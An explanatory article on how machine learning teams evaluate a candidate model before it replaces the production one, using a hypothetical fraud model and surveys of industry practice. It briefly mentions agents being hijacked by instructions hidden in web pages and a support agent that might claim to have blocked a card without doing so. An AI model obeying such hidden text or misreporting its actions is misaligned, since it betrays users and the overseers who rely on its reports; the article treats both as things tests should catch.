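# How machine learning teams test a model before it replaces the one in production

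## What happens between training a model and releasing it?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. To make a model that detects card fraud, for instance, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs on past payments mostly match which ones turned out to be fraudulent. Companies also use such models to rank search results, filter spam and answer customers' questions, and they replace them often. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) reports that the company runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and that its teams retrain many live models daily or weekly.

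A new model (the candidate) may be worse than the one now serving users (the incumbent) in ways that appear only in real use, so teams test it in steps before releasing it fully. They first compare the two models' scores on held-out data, meaning stored examples not used in training. Then they run the candidate on live requests without showing anyone its outputs (a shadow test). If it passes, they release it to a small share of users (a canary release), and then either extend it to everyone or withdraw it.

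Companies order and name the stages differently. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, describes a typical path from shadow test to canary to A/B test, a randomised experiment comparing the two versions. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers and found that there were usually one to four stages.

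### One candidate, step by step

A hypothetical company processes a million card payments a week, of which about 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model gives every payment a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the payment waits while a reviewer phones the cardholder. The company retrains the model every Monday, and this Monday's candidate uses one new input, the age of the customer's account.

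To train or test a model, the company needs payments whose outcome it knows. Each payment's recorded outcome, "fraud" or "honest", is called its label. The company learns of frauds the model missed only when cardholders dispute the charges, so it waits six weeks before trusting a week's labels. Real teams face delays too. An engineer at a small finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions always came at least two weeks late.

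The company then divides its labelled payments by date. The oldest fifty weeks are the training data, which the training procedure uses to set the weights. The following week is the validation data, which the team uses to choose between versions and set the threshold. The newest labelled week is the test data, which the team leaves alone until it has made those choices. *Datasets*, part of Google's machine learning course, explains why two sets are not enough. If a team keeps adjusting a model after looking at its test score, the model ends up fitting the peculiarities of that test set. Examples that appear in both the training and test data also make the test score unreliable. The course describes a spam filter whose test score was suspiciously high because many of the test emails were copies of training emails.

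Now the team scores the candidate. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the standard measures. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. An honest payment that the model flags is a false positive; a fraud that it lets through is a false negative. On the test week the results come out like this, with a useless model that flags nothing added for comparison:

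| | Flags nothing | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 0 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 2,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged (false positives) | 0 | 500 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.90% | 99.92% |
| Precision | none to measure | 75% | 80% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 80% |

The useless model is right 99.8% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud detector. Raising recall tends to reduce precision, since a lower threshold catches more fraud but also holds up more honest customers. This step can reveal that training went wrong. If recall had come out at 20%, the team would suspect corrupt data or a bug and go no further. Yan's 2020 *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production* advises holding out at least the latest seven days of data and having the pipeline stop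 automatically on a bad result: "Better to have a stale model in production than a misbehaving one."

The candidate catches 100 more frauds than the incumbent overall. It catches 220 that the incumbent missed, but misses 120 that the incumbent caught. Each of those 120 is a negative flip, and 90 of them are gift-card purchases. A team will see this pattern if it scores gift cards as a separate slice of the test data, but not if it looks only at the total. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, calls for checking before promotion that a new model performs better than the current one and performs consistently across segments of the data. Here the team decides that the 220 newly caught frauds are worth more than the 120 newly missed ones and proceeds with the candidate.

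By this point the newest payment in the training data is eight weeks old, which is a long time in fraud detection. Yan recommends that once a model passes, the team retrain it on all the data, including the held-out week, and release the result. The released model is then more current, but it has never been tested on held-out data. The earlier test evaluated only the training procedure, so the team has to rely on the live stages to test the model itself. The company in the example instead releases the model that it tested.

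In the shadow test, the candidate receives a copy of every live payment, and the company logs its scores without acting on them. On an ordinary day the current model flags about 290 payments, while the candidate flags 900. The difference comes from the new input, the account's age. When it is missing, the training code fills in the average age but the live code fills in zero, so long-standing customers look like new ones. Engineers call this kind of mismatch training-serving skew. The test on stored data could not have exposed it, because the team prepared that data with the training code. For this reason, Uber requires missing values to be handled the same way in training and in live use. In 2025, shadow tests covered over 75% of its critical online uses.

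After correcting the live code, the company runs the candidate on 5% of payments for two weeks as a canary release. The candidate checks 100,000 payments, flags about 200 and holds up about 40 honest customers. Twenty-five of those 40 give up on their purchase, compared with about a third under the incumbent. Many are travellers who cannot take a phone call. The stored data did not reveal this problem because it records how customers reacted to the incumbent's flags, and the candidate flags different people. The company switches to text messages for travellers and tries again. The canary provides little information about recall while it runs, since disputes over those payments will take another six weeks to arrive.

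After that, the company extends the new model to all payments and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back, which is called a rollback. Uber's platform rolls back automatically to the last version that worked if error rates, response times or processor use cross set limits.

### How this differs from testing code

Ordinary software tests are still useful. The account-age fault was in the code, and an engineer could have found it by feeding in a record with a missing age and checking for the one correct output. The model itself can't be tested this way.

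A programmer who tests a tax calculator can work out the right tax by hand, but a team that tests a model for payments has no such way to get the right output for a payment nobody has seen yet. Labels give the right output only for past cases, and if someone could write down the right output for every new one, the company would not need the model. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, treats this lack of known answers as a severe case of what software testers call the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer.

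The survey defines the correctness of a model h as E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], the probability that the model's output h(x) matches the truth c(x) for a future case x. Because future cases aren't available yet, a team can only compute the share of m stored examples on which the output matches the label. Part of the gap between the two numbers comes from chance in which examples were sampled, and it shrinks as m grows. The rest comes from changes in the world since the test week, and adding more old data can't remove it.

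So a pass is an estimate of whether the system is good enough. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of a gate, the rule that blocks a release unless the system achieves a required test result. A gate is sound at level δ if the chance that it accepts a system that truly falls short is at most δ, a limit programmers do not normally attach to a unit test.

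Errors in a model also have to be fixed differently from errors in ordinary code. The candidate missed 400 frauds, and none of those misses comes from a bug on a particular line. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) points out that a learned system contains no explicit rule for an engineer to correct. The team has to change the training data or the settings and train again, which can change all the weights at once. Suppose the team adds several thousand gift-card frauds to win back the 90 it lost. The next candidate may well catch them but lose some hotel-booking frauds that nobody was checking. A patch to ordinary code can break distant functions too, but an engineer can read the patch and trace what depends on it. With a model, the practical way to find out what broke is to rerun the whole evaluation suite, the fixed collection of tests that every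 candidate takes.

The team can't write all its tests before training the model, though many programmers like to write tests first. Google's *Production ML systems* explains that nobody knows before training what level of error is achievable, so the team has to discover it during development and then hold later versions to it.

Language models add further randomness, because the same prompt can produce different text on two runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which a single run per test case missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed. Testers can also mistake random variation for a real change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests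 an unannounced change in the supplier's infrastructure as the cause, though random variation could have produced the same result.

### What sets off a test

Alenezi describes a deployed system as a bundle of the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the model's inputs, the weights, any prompt, and the runtime environment. Behaviour depends on the whole bundle, so changing any part makes a new candidate.

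Teams routinely retrain conventional models as fresh data comes in. Google Cloud lists retraining on a schedule, when new labelled examples arrive, after a visible drop in performance, after a marked shift in the incoming data, and on demand. Teams tend to choose the schedule for convenience. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. One called the choice of interval "finger to the wind", and none reported a scientific procedure for making it.

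Switching to a new architecture, such as from decision trees to a neural network, is a larger change, and Yan singles it out as a time to watch speed and stability in the shadow test. Engineers can also change a model's outputs without retraining it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore applies the same offline check, shadow traffic and canary to a new serving engine, new hardware or a new quantization scheme (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) as to new weights.

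Companies that rent a language model from a supplier don't control when they have to replace it, because the supplier decides when to retire the old version. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with over a dozen products built on such models, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. Companies also need to check their prompts, which *AI Assurance* (2026) treats as specifications of behaviour that a newer model may interpret differently, for instance by following an instruction more strictly. Answering one user's question may also take several model calls, each of which needs its own retest.

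*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moves to a new model. Engineers run a stored set of tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run regression tests on the current workload, add any failures to the stored set, and start the cycle again if there were any. The first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut that to a couple of weeks.

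Many applications switch models without testing the replacement first. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the messages describing them mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. The true rate of testing is probably higher than 4.5%, because these messages leave out a lot and 11% of the changes added a line of checking code.

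### The two questions behind a release decision

Whoever approves the release has to decide whether the new model is good enough and whether it is at least as good as the one in production. These two questions are easy to confuse.

A fixed threshold, such as recall of at least 75%, tests whether the candidate is good enough. Alenezi's formal definition of an acceptable system is a list of measures with a limit on each, and it doesn't include a comparison with the incumbent. Google's course recommends both using a threshold and comparing the candidate with the previous version, because each misses some problems. The comparison catches a sudden drop, such as one caused by a bug, but can miss a slow decline. Suppose the fraud team tolerates a loss of one point of recall per release because so small a difference could be noise. Starting from 80%, ten candidates in a row could pass and leave recall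 at 70%. A threshold of 75% would have stopped the sixth. But if the team used only that threshold, a candidate at 76% could replace an incumbent at 90%.

A candidate can outperform the production model and still miss the minimum standard for release. For example, if fraudsters change tactics, the production model's recall on the latest labelled week might fall to 60% while the candidate reaches 68%, which is still below the minimum. Blocking the candidate would leave the worse model in production, so preferring a stale model to a misbehaving one makes sense only while the stale model still works. Here, the team should probably release the candidate and add manual review until a better model is available.

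A first release has no incumbent, so the team has to compare the candidate with a simple substitute. For a model that ranks products, Yan suggests sorting them by yesterday's sales. When a supplier is retiring a language model, the team does have an incumbent. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* counts the old model as an advantage because it gives the team a benchmark for acceptable quality. But the team has to run it on the test cases and save the outputs before the supplier shuts it down, because the team can't query it or roll back to it afterwards.

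## How do teams test models in practice?

Few real teams run every step the fraud company ran. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests for machine learning systems, based on Google's experience with products such as ad click prediction. They interviewed 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of the teams had in place. Later researchers interviewed engineers at other companies and examined the logs of Google's training systems. Since 2025, several groups have also studied how teams test products built on language models.

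### Google's checklist

The 28 tests come in four groups of seven. The data tests check the inputs. For example, a team can list the plausible values for each input (an adult is between one and ten feet tall) and have a program check incoming records against them. The model tests include checking whether a much simpler model would do as well, and whether better scores on stored data go with better results among users. A team can check the latter by running a deliberately worsened model in a small A/B test. The infrastructure tests cover training and release, including canaries and rollbacks, and the monitoring tests cover the live system.

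A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for a test that runs automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points within each group, and its final score is the lowest of the four totals. If the fraud company has 5 points for data, 4 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, its score is 1. Automating another data test would not change the score, but adding an automatic monitoring check that training and live code compute the same account age would raise it to 2. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four groups important, but they admit that an engineer can do useful work without changing the score.

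| Score | How Breck and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious gaps |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass that may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing, suitable for critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional |

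They calibrated these descriptions against several of Google's own systems and found that the scores matched people's general impressions. They did not compare the scores with outage records, so it is unknown whether a system that scores 4 fails less often than one that scores 1.

The most worrying gap was in testing for training-serving skew, the kind of fault that made the fraud candidate flag 900 payments a day. Breck and colleagues call this "perhaps the most important and least implemented test", because skew had caused live failures at many teams. The test is hard to do because a team has to log a sample of live inputs and compare them with what the training code would have computed for the same cases. Few teams had end-to-end tests of their pipeline either, and those tests often left out training, which tended to be a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

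Canary releases were common, usually because teams' release software made them easy. One team without such software had tried a canary release once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again. Convenience seems to have influenced which tests teams ran at least as much as risk did. Breck and colleagues also scored an imaginary system built on TFX, Google's standard platform for training and releasing models. It came out as "reasonably tested" even though its owners had only followed the standard recommendations.

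Some teams discovered gaps in their testing during the interview. One had no tests for the thousand-line file that computed all its model's inputs. Another ran a global service and realised it could not tell if predictions went bad in a single country. That team relied heavily on its own members using the product, which does little to reveal problems affecting users unlike them. Several small teams assumed that a larger team supplying their data, or running the service around their model, would catch any problem.

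All 36 teams worked at one company with a strong testing culture, and they described their own practices to colleagues. Adoption was probably lower elsewhere in 2017, but the interviews can't confirm this.

### Who approves a release

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* reports on interviews with 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022. Retraining ran on a schedule, but the engineers read the validation results themselves and supervised each promotion from one stage to the next, sometimes over a long period. The interviewers had expected to find the sort of automation that Breck and colleagues recommended, in which a system approves or vetoes every new model before it reaches users.

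The engineers worked on products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars, at companies with under 100 to over 1,000 employees. The researchers found the first six through professional contacts. That group leaned towards large firms in the western United States, so the researchers advertised in online communities for the rest. Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing models in stages.

Eight said their teams had agreed on a product metric with managers, analysts or customers before the first release. A product metric measures something the business cares about, such as the share of users who click on a result or the share who cancel. A candidate moved to a wider stage only if it improved that metric. At a company that makes website-building software, the product team approved a full release if a significantly larger share of people subscribed. An engineering manager in banking thought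 many projects failed because teams showed their bosses precision and recall curves instead of the measures everyone else had to meet. If the fraud company worked this way, it would treat higher recall as a reason to begin the canary, and would base the full release decision on money saved and customers kept.

Retraining takes a long time, so when a live model failed, the engineers interviewed often added a hand-written rule to correct its output. One team's model kept missing the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in so many ways. Relabelling the training data would have taken a lot of work, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. These rules accumulate, and an engineer at a large company said that removing them was too risky even after the model had improved. A team in that position needs to test the candidate model together with its rules, since users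 see only their combined output.

Shankar and colleagues stopped recruiting once new interviews produced no new themes. That is a sensible way to find out which practices exist, but eighteen people are too few to show how common each one is. The researchers also didn't collect failure rates, so their study can't show whether human review of each promotion catches more bad models than an automatic check would.

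### Why most trained models never go live

Logs record what teams did, whereas people in interviews may describe what they mean to do. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 3,000 pipelines at Google. A pipeline is the automated sequence that prepares data, trains a model and releases it. Over about four months, these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models. Around 80% of the models never went live, even though the study included only pipelines that had released at least one model.

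The four in five candidate models that were not released did not necessarily fail their tests. A model may stay unreleased because it does worse than the previous one, because it fails a check, or because the release system limits how often models can change. All 3,000 pipelines ran on TFX, which includes ready-made steps for checking data and models and blocking a bad release, but only about half of the pipelines used them. In the others, something other than these standard checks must have stopped the models.

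Xin and colleagues found no simple explanation for why some models were released and others were not. The data had changed about as much for released models as for unreleased ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a model's data and the previous model's data averaged 0.11 for released models and 0.10 for the others. The training code was unchanged from the previous run about 84% of the time for released models and 85% for unreleased ones. Release rates varied somewhat by type of model but were below 60% for every type.

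They also ruled out limits on release frequency because the average model took 168 hours to train while releases came about 40 hours apart. This argument is weak because pipelines can train several models at once. These pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, so finished models could easily have arrived more often than the system would release them.

Some of the unreleased models were useful anyway. A pipeline may use one as the starting point for training the next model, or train several versions side by side for an experiment. Shankar and colleagues similarly respond to the popular claim that 90% of models never reach production by pointing out that teams that experiment constantly will produce many versions and release only the best.

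In the logs, analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of all computing, more than training did. Xin and colleagues therefore tried to predict which runs would end in a release, so that Google could skip the others. Their classifier used only information available before training began and reached a balanced accuracy of 80% (the average of its accuracy on released and on unreleased models). They estimated that it could save half of the wasted computing without delaying any release.

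### What changed with language models

The fraud company can compare its model's outputs with recorded outcomes, but a team that builds a chatbot on another company's language model usually starts with no labelled data, and its users may disagree about what a good answer is. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build such products for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Twelve said they began with "vibe checks", trying out the system and forming an impression. These checks can be fairly methodical. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each one in a large spreadsheet.

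Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 used some automated tests. Only three used a language model as a grader. Some consulted public benchmarks when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on their product. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

Teams often found it easier to collect test results than to use them, and seventeen participants struggled to turn results into improvements. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents might get a low score for groundedness, meaning that its answers don't stick to those documents. The cause could be the prompt, the search step that fetches the documents, the model, or a combination, and the team can't tell from the score which to change. One participant had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product over a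 bad groundedness score, and nobody would answer. Another described teams that learned of problems late, released anyway and promised to deal with them afterwards. Such companies run tests but don't make release depend on the results.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that reading outputs and judging them by feel is a necessary adaptation to language models, which researchers should support instead of trying to replace. They contrast this view with two earlier studies that treated manual testing as a problem to solve. Zhou and colleagues studied people, mostly academics, who built text-generation systems before the recent boom, and found that 71% trusted manual inspection over automated scores. Nahar and colleagues, who held 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses at Microsoft, found that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. All three studies show that people keep reading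 outputs by hand, but none shows that this produces better products than a well-built automated suite. A shortage of labelled examples might explain the habit just as well.

Many newer products are agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Teams in regulated fields said that building a test set took months of expert work, and a team that adapted its agent to each client found that no single test set would fit. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost. Coding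 agents are easier to check because the team can run the code.

In the survey, 74% said that people check the agent's outputs, 52% used a language model as a grader, and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 of the 86 respondents with deployed agents answered this question, so 74% is 23 people. That figure also includes both experts judging test outputs during development and staff approving an agent's actions in daily use, and only the experts' checks are testing before release. Among the interviewed teams, every team that used a model as a grader also used human review. Some sent experts the answers that the grader was unsure of, along with a random sample of the rest.

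Some of these teams had tailored both their prompts and their tests to one model, and one team kept its old model running alongside the new one because upgrading could break its agent. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their respondents came largely from their own networks, and the models those teams used, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now several generations old.

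LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey also suggests that monitoring is more common than advance testing. It found that 89% of organisations have some way to observe what their agents do, while 52.4% run offline evaluations, meaning tests outside live use. LangChain sells tools for building and monitoring agents, so its respondents may well be keener on such tools than the average company.

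### Tests in the code of public agents

Many agents are open source, so researchers can check some of their testing practices without asking the teams. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub and found ordinary software tests in 87.3% of them. Only 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks, which test what the agent chooses to do. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has tests of whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools.

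Only eight projects tested whether hostile text could take control of the agent, for example by getting it to follow instructions hidden in a web page. A public repository is an incomplete record because a team may also run private tests. Dai and colleagues also point out that finding a test in a repository doesn't show that the protection it covers works once the agent is in use.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly ten widely used agents are tested. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's outputs, such as the lines that read the model's tool call and run the tool. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in this output-handling code, from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent.

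A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass, so the researchers planted small errors in this code, one at a time. On average, 34% of the errors made a test fail. The researchers chose only popular projects with a working test suite, so tests for a typical agent would probably catch fewer.

Agent testing has much the same gap as model testing at Google in 2017, where teams rarely tested for skew. Skew comes from the code that prepares a model's inputs, and the agent faults come from the code that acts on its outputs. Both are ordinary code that programmers know how to test.

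None of these researchers measured whether teams that test more have fewer failures after release. Xiong and colleagues come closest with HarnessTester, a tool that writes tests for the code around the model. They tried it on 250 past bugs in the agents, and its tests caught 43, while those from the best competing tool caught 2. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, of which 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. More thorough tests clearly can find real faults, although these missed 207 of the 250 old bugs.

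## What belongs in an evaluation suite, and how does it stay valid?

An evaluation suite is usually built around a sample of real cases, which the team scores as a whole and slice by slice. The team adds tests of particular behaviours, cases that earlier versions got wrong, and measurements of speed and cost. Teams can easily build a test that a bad model passes or a good one fails, and even a sound suite goes out of date.

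### Choosing the held-out sample

A score on held-out data predicts live performance only if that data resembles the data the model will process after release. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents 142 datasets for testing models on tabular data, uses fraud detection to show that the right sample depends on the model's task. An investigator looking for fraud among past payments can hold out a random sample, because the payments to be checked come from the same period as the training data. A company trying to stop new fraud has to split its payments by date, because a random split would make its model look better than it is.

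A random split can put related examples in both the training and test data. Suppose thieves make five payments with each of ten stolen cards, and the company puts a random fifth of all payments in the test set. About ten of the 50 frauds end up there, nearly all from cards that also have payments in the training data. A model that only memorised stolen card numbers would catch almost all ten. In live use it would catch almost none, because those cards have been cancelled by the time the company has labels it trusts. If the company instead keeps each card's payments together, with eight cards in the training data and two in the test data, the memorising model catches none of the ten test frauds, which correctly reflects how it would perform in live use.

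Splitting data by date prevents much of the leakage between training and test data, but a thief may use the same card before and after the cut-off. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, advises that medical records following patients over time may need to be split by both patient and date.

The fraud company's date split tests the model on payments closer in time to its training data than those it will see in production. The test week begins one week after the training data end, but when the model goes live, its newest training payment will be eight weeks old. The team could measure the effect of this longer gap by training one extra model on data that stop eight weeks before the test week.

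Information can also leak through the inputs. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) predicted how long jobs would run on a shared computing network in France. They removed inputs such as the memory a job had used, because that information isn't available before a job starts. They then compared ways of splitting 347,611 past jobs into training and test sets. The best model had an R² of 0.70 on a random split and 0.24 on the latest fifth of the jobs, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

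Those were two different models, but one simple method can be compared directly across both splits. Predicting each job from a running average of the same user's earlier jobs scored 0.64 on a random split and −0.16 on the time split, probably because people submit similar jobs in a row and a random split leaves most of a job's neighbours in the training data.

Leakage is not always this serious. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured its effect on AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case (a fraud, say) above a random negative one. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time raised AUC by 0.023 on average, and on datasets without real change over time it made almost no difference. Choosing between versions by their test scores raised it by 0.040 across a much larger collection of datasets. This problem grows each time a team reuses a test set.

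Splitting by group gives equally mixed results. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) audited seven datasets. Holding out whole groups of students lowered the score by only 0.062 on one dataset, but on another a linear model's R² fell from 0.438 to −0.060. A team has to try both splits on its own data to know how much its score will drop.

Leakage can change whether the candidate or the incumbent wins, because it can raise one model's score more than the other's. *TabReD* (2024) found that models ranked differently on random and time-based test sets, and suggests that methods built from decision trees may have benefited from leakage in the random ones. A company that used a random test set to decide whether to replace its decision trees with a neural network could therefore reject the better model.

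### Slices and behavioural tests

Slices show where a model makes errors, such as on the gift cards that the fraud candidate handled badly. But a slice contains whatever examples turned up, and a model may get many of them right for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this with two research models that classified text as positive or negative. On real sentences containing a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. On made-up sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", they were right 26% and 70% of the time.

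Ribeiro and colleagues' method, CheckList, borrows from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and tries to write three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. Templates can generate hundreds, for instance by filling the gaps in "I didn't love the food" with other verbs and nouns.
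- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial model changed its prediction 20.8% of the time.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. After the researchers added insults such as "You are lame" to tweets, Google's model rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive.

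The last two need no labels, because the tester only has to know how the output should respond to the change. They also work for conventional models. The fraud company could check that its model's score stays the same when a shop's name appears in capitals, and that it doesn't fall when the cardholder has just entered several wrong PINs.

CheckList helped the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model find many new bugs in about five hours, even though the model was already well tested, including on negation and emojis. In a separate experiment, 18 people in three groups of only six each had two hours to test an unfamiliar model. Those given both CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 bugs worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those without help. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a new rater gave nearly identical totals.

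Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) later ran tests of this kind on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They applied 36 types of change to inputs for GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old. The models did not respond to the changes as expected in 18% of about 550,000 tests.

Many of those failures were false alarms. Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that the group checked 937 of them by hand and judged about 62% to be real. In the others, a paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or two different answers might both have been acceptable. Terragni suggests running such tests whenever the model or prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. This is sensible because many of the false alarms will affect both the current model and the candidate.

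### Past failures, speed and cost

The simplest way to find good test cases is to collect real failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, engineering guidance from January 2026, says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, and recommends looking for them in bug reports and support requests. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small set can detect them. For live products, Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds the rule that after each incident, the team responsible writes a test for it and keeps that test in the suite permanently.

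This is less simple for a model that the team trains itself. The obvious fix for a missed fraud is to add it to the training data, but testing the model on that payment then shows only whether the model has memorized it. The company has to keep some examples of each new type of fraud out of training, even though they are the most useful ones for training.

A fixed set of tasks also lets a team compare models' speed and cost. Anthropic recommends tracking response time, error rates, cost per task and the number of tokens used. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A candidate that answers slightly better but uses three times as many tokens may not be worth releasing. For the fraud model, a late score can be as bad as a wrong one, because the shop won't wait for it.

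### Grading answers that have no single right form

Suppose the card company also has a support agent built on a rented language model. When a cardholder reports a lost card, the agent should confirm who they are, block the card and explain what happens next. The company can't compare the conversation with one correct transcript, because many conversations would be acceptable.

Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people. Here, code can check whether the card is blocked in the company's database. That is a better test than looking for "your card is blocked" in the reply, since the agent may write this without having blocked the card. Code costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it can reject good answers in an unexpected form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader required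 "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

A model grader is a second language model that reads the conversation and applies written criteria, such as whether the agent explained the next steps clearly. It can judge things that code can't, but it costs more and may give the same answer different grades. Human experts are the most reliable graders, but they are slow and expensive, so teams mostly use them to check the model grader.

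Whichever grader it uses, the team must decide whether to judge the agent's steps or only the result. Anthropic advises judging the result in most cases, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't think of. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking steps, and gives the example of a test that fails an agent for answering a question about today's weather without searching the web. The two recommendations are compatible if the team checks only the steps that are required whatever the result. An agent that blocks a card without confirming the caller's identity has failed even if the caller was who they claimed to be, and one of Anthropic's examples requires an identity check before a refund.

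### Checking a model grader against people

To find out whether a model grader can be trusted, the company has experts mark a sample of answers and then compares the grader's verdicts with theirs. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers on which they match. It can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose the experts mark 200 of the support agent's answers and judge 180 good and 20 bad:

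| | Good answers passed (of 180) | Bad answers passed (of 20) | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Agent's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 180 | 20 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Current grader | 171 | 8 | 91.5% | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Newer grader model | 176 | 12 | 92% | 0.46 | 94% |

If the experts pass 90% of answers, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but catches no bad answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the grader and the experts would agree if they kept their own pass rates but marked answers at random. The company should also measure agreement separately on good and bad answers, since passing a bad answer may do it far more harm than failing a good one.

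The table also shows why the company has to repeat the check when it changes the grader's model. The newer model agrees with the experts slightly more often, but it passes 12 of the 20 bad answers instead of 8. The agent's reported score rises from 89.5% to 94% even though its answers are the same. If the company switched graders between testing the incumbent and testing the candidate, it could mistake this rise for an improvement. It should keep the grader's version fixed, save the answers that the experts marked, and grade both models again after any switch.

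Model graders also have known biases. They tend to favour longer answers, may favour whichever of two answers comes first, and can give higher scores to text from their own model family. A team can check for length bias by comparing the grader's errors on long and short answers, and for order bias by swapping the answers and seeing whether the verdict changes. Bias towards the grader's own family matters most when the candidate and the incumbent come from different suppliers and the grader comes from one of them.

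Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate grader for each quality being judged. It also says that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the company's own experts disagree about what counts as a clear explanation, the company needs to rewrite the criteria before blaming the grader.

### Tests of new abilities and tests for regressions

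A suite needs some tasks that the current model mostly fails and others that it almost always passes. For example, a support agent might complete only 20% of tasks in which a customer disputes several linked charges. Those tasks are useful for testing new abilities because they leave plenty of room for improvement. Blocking a lost card belongs among the regression tests, where nearly every case should pass and any drop needs an explanation.

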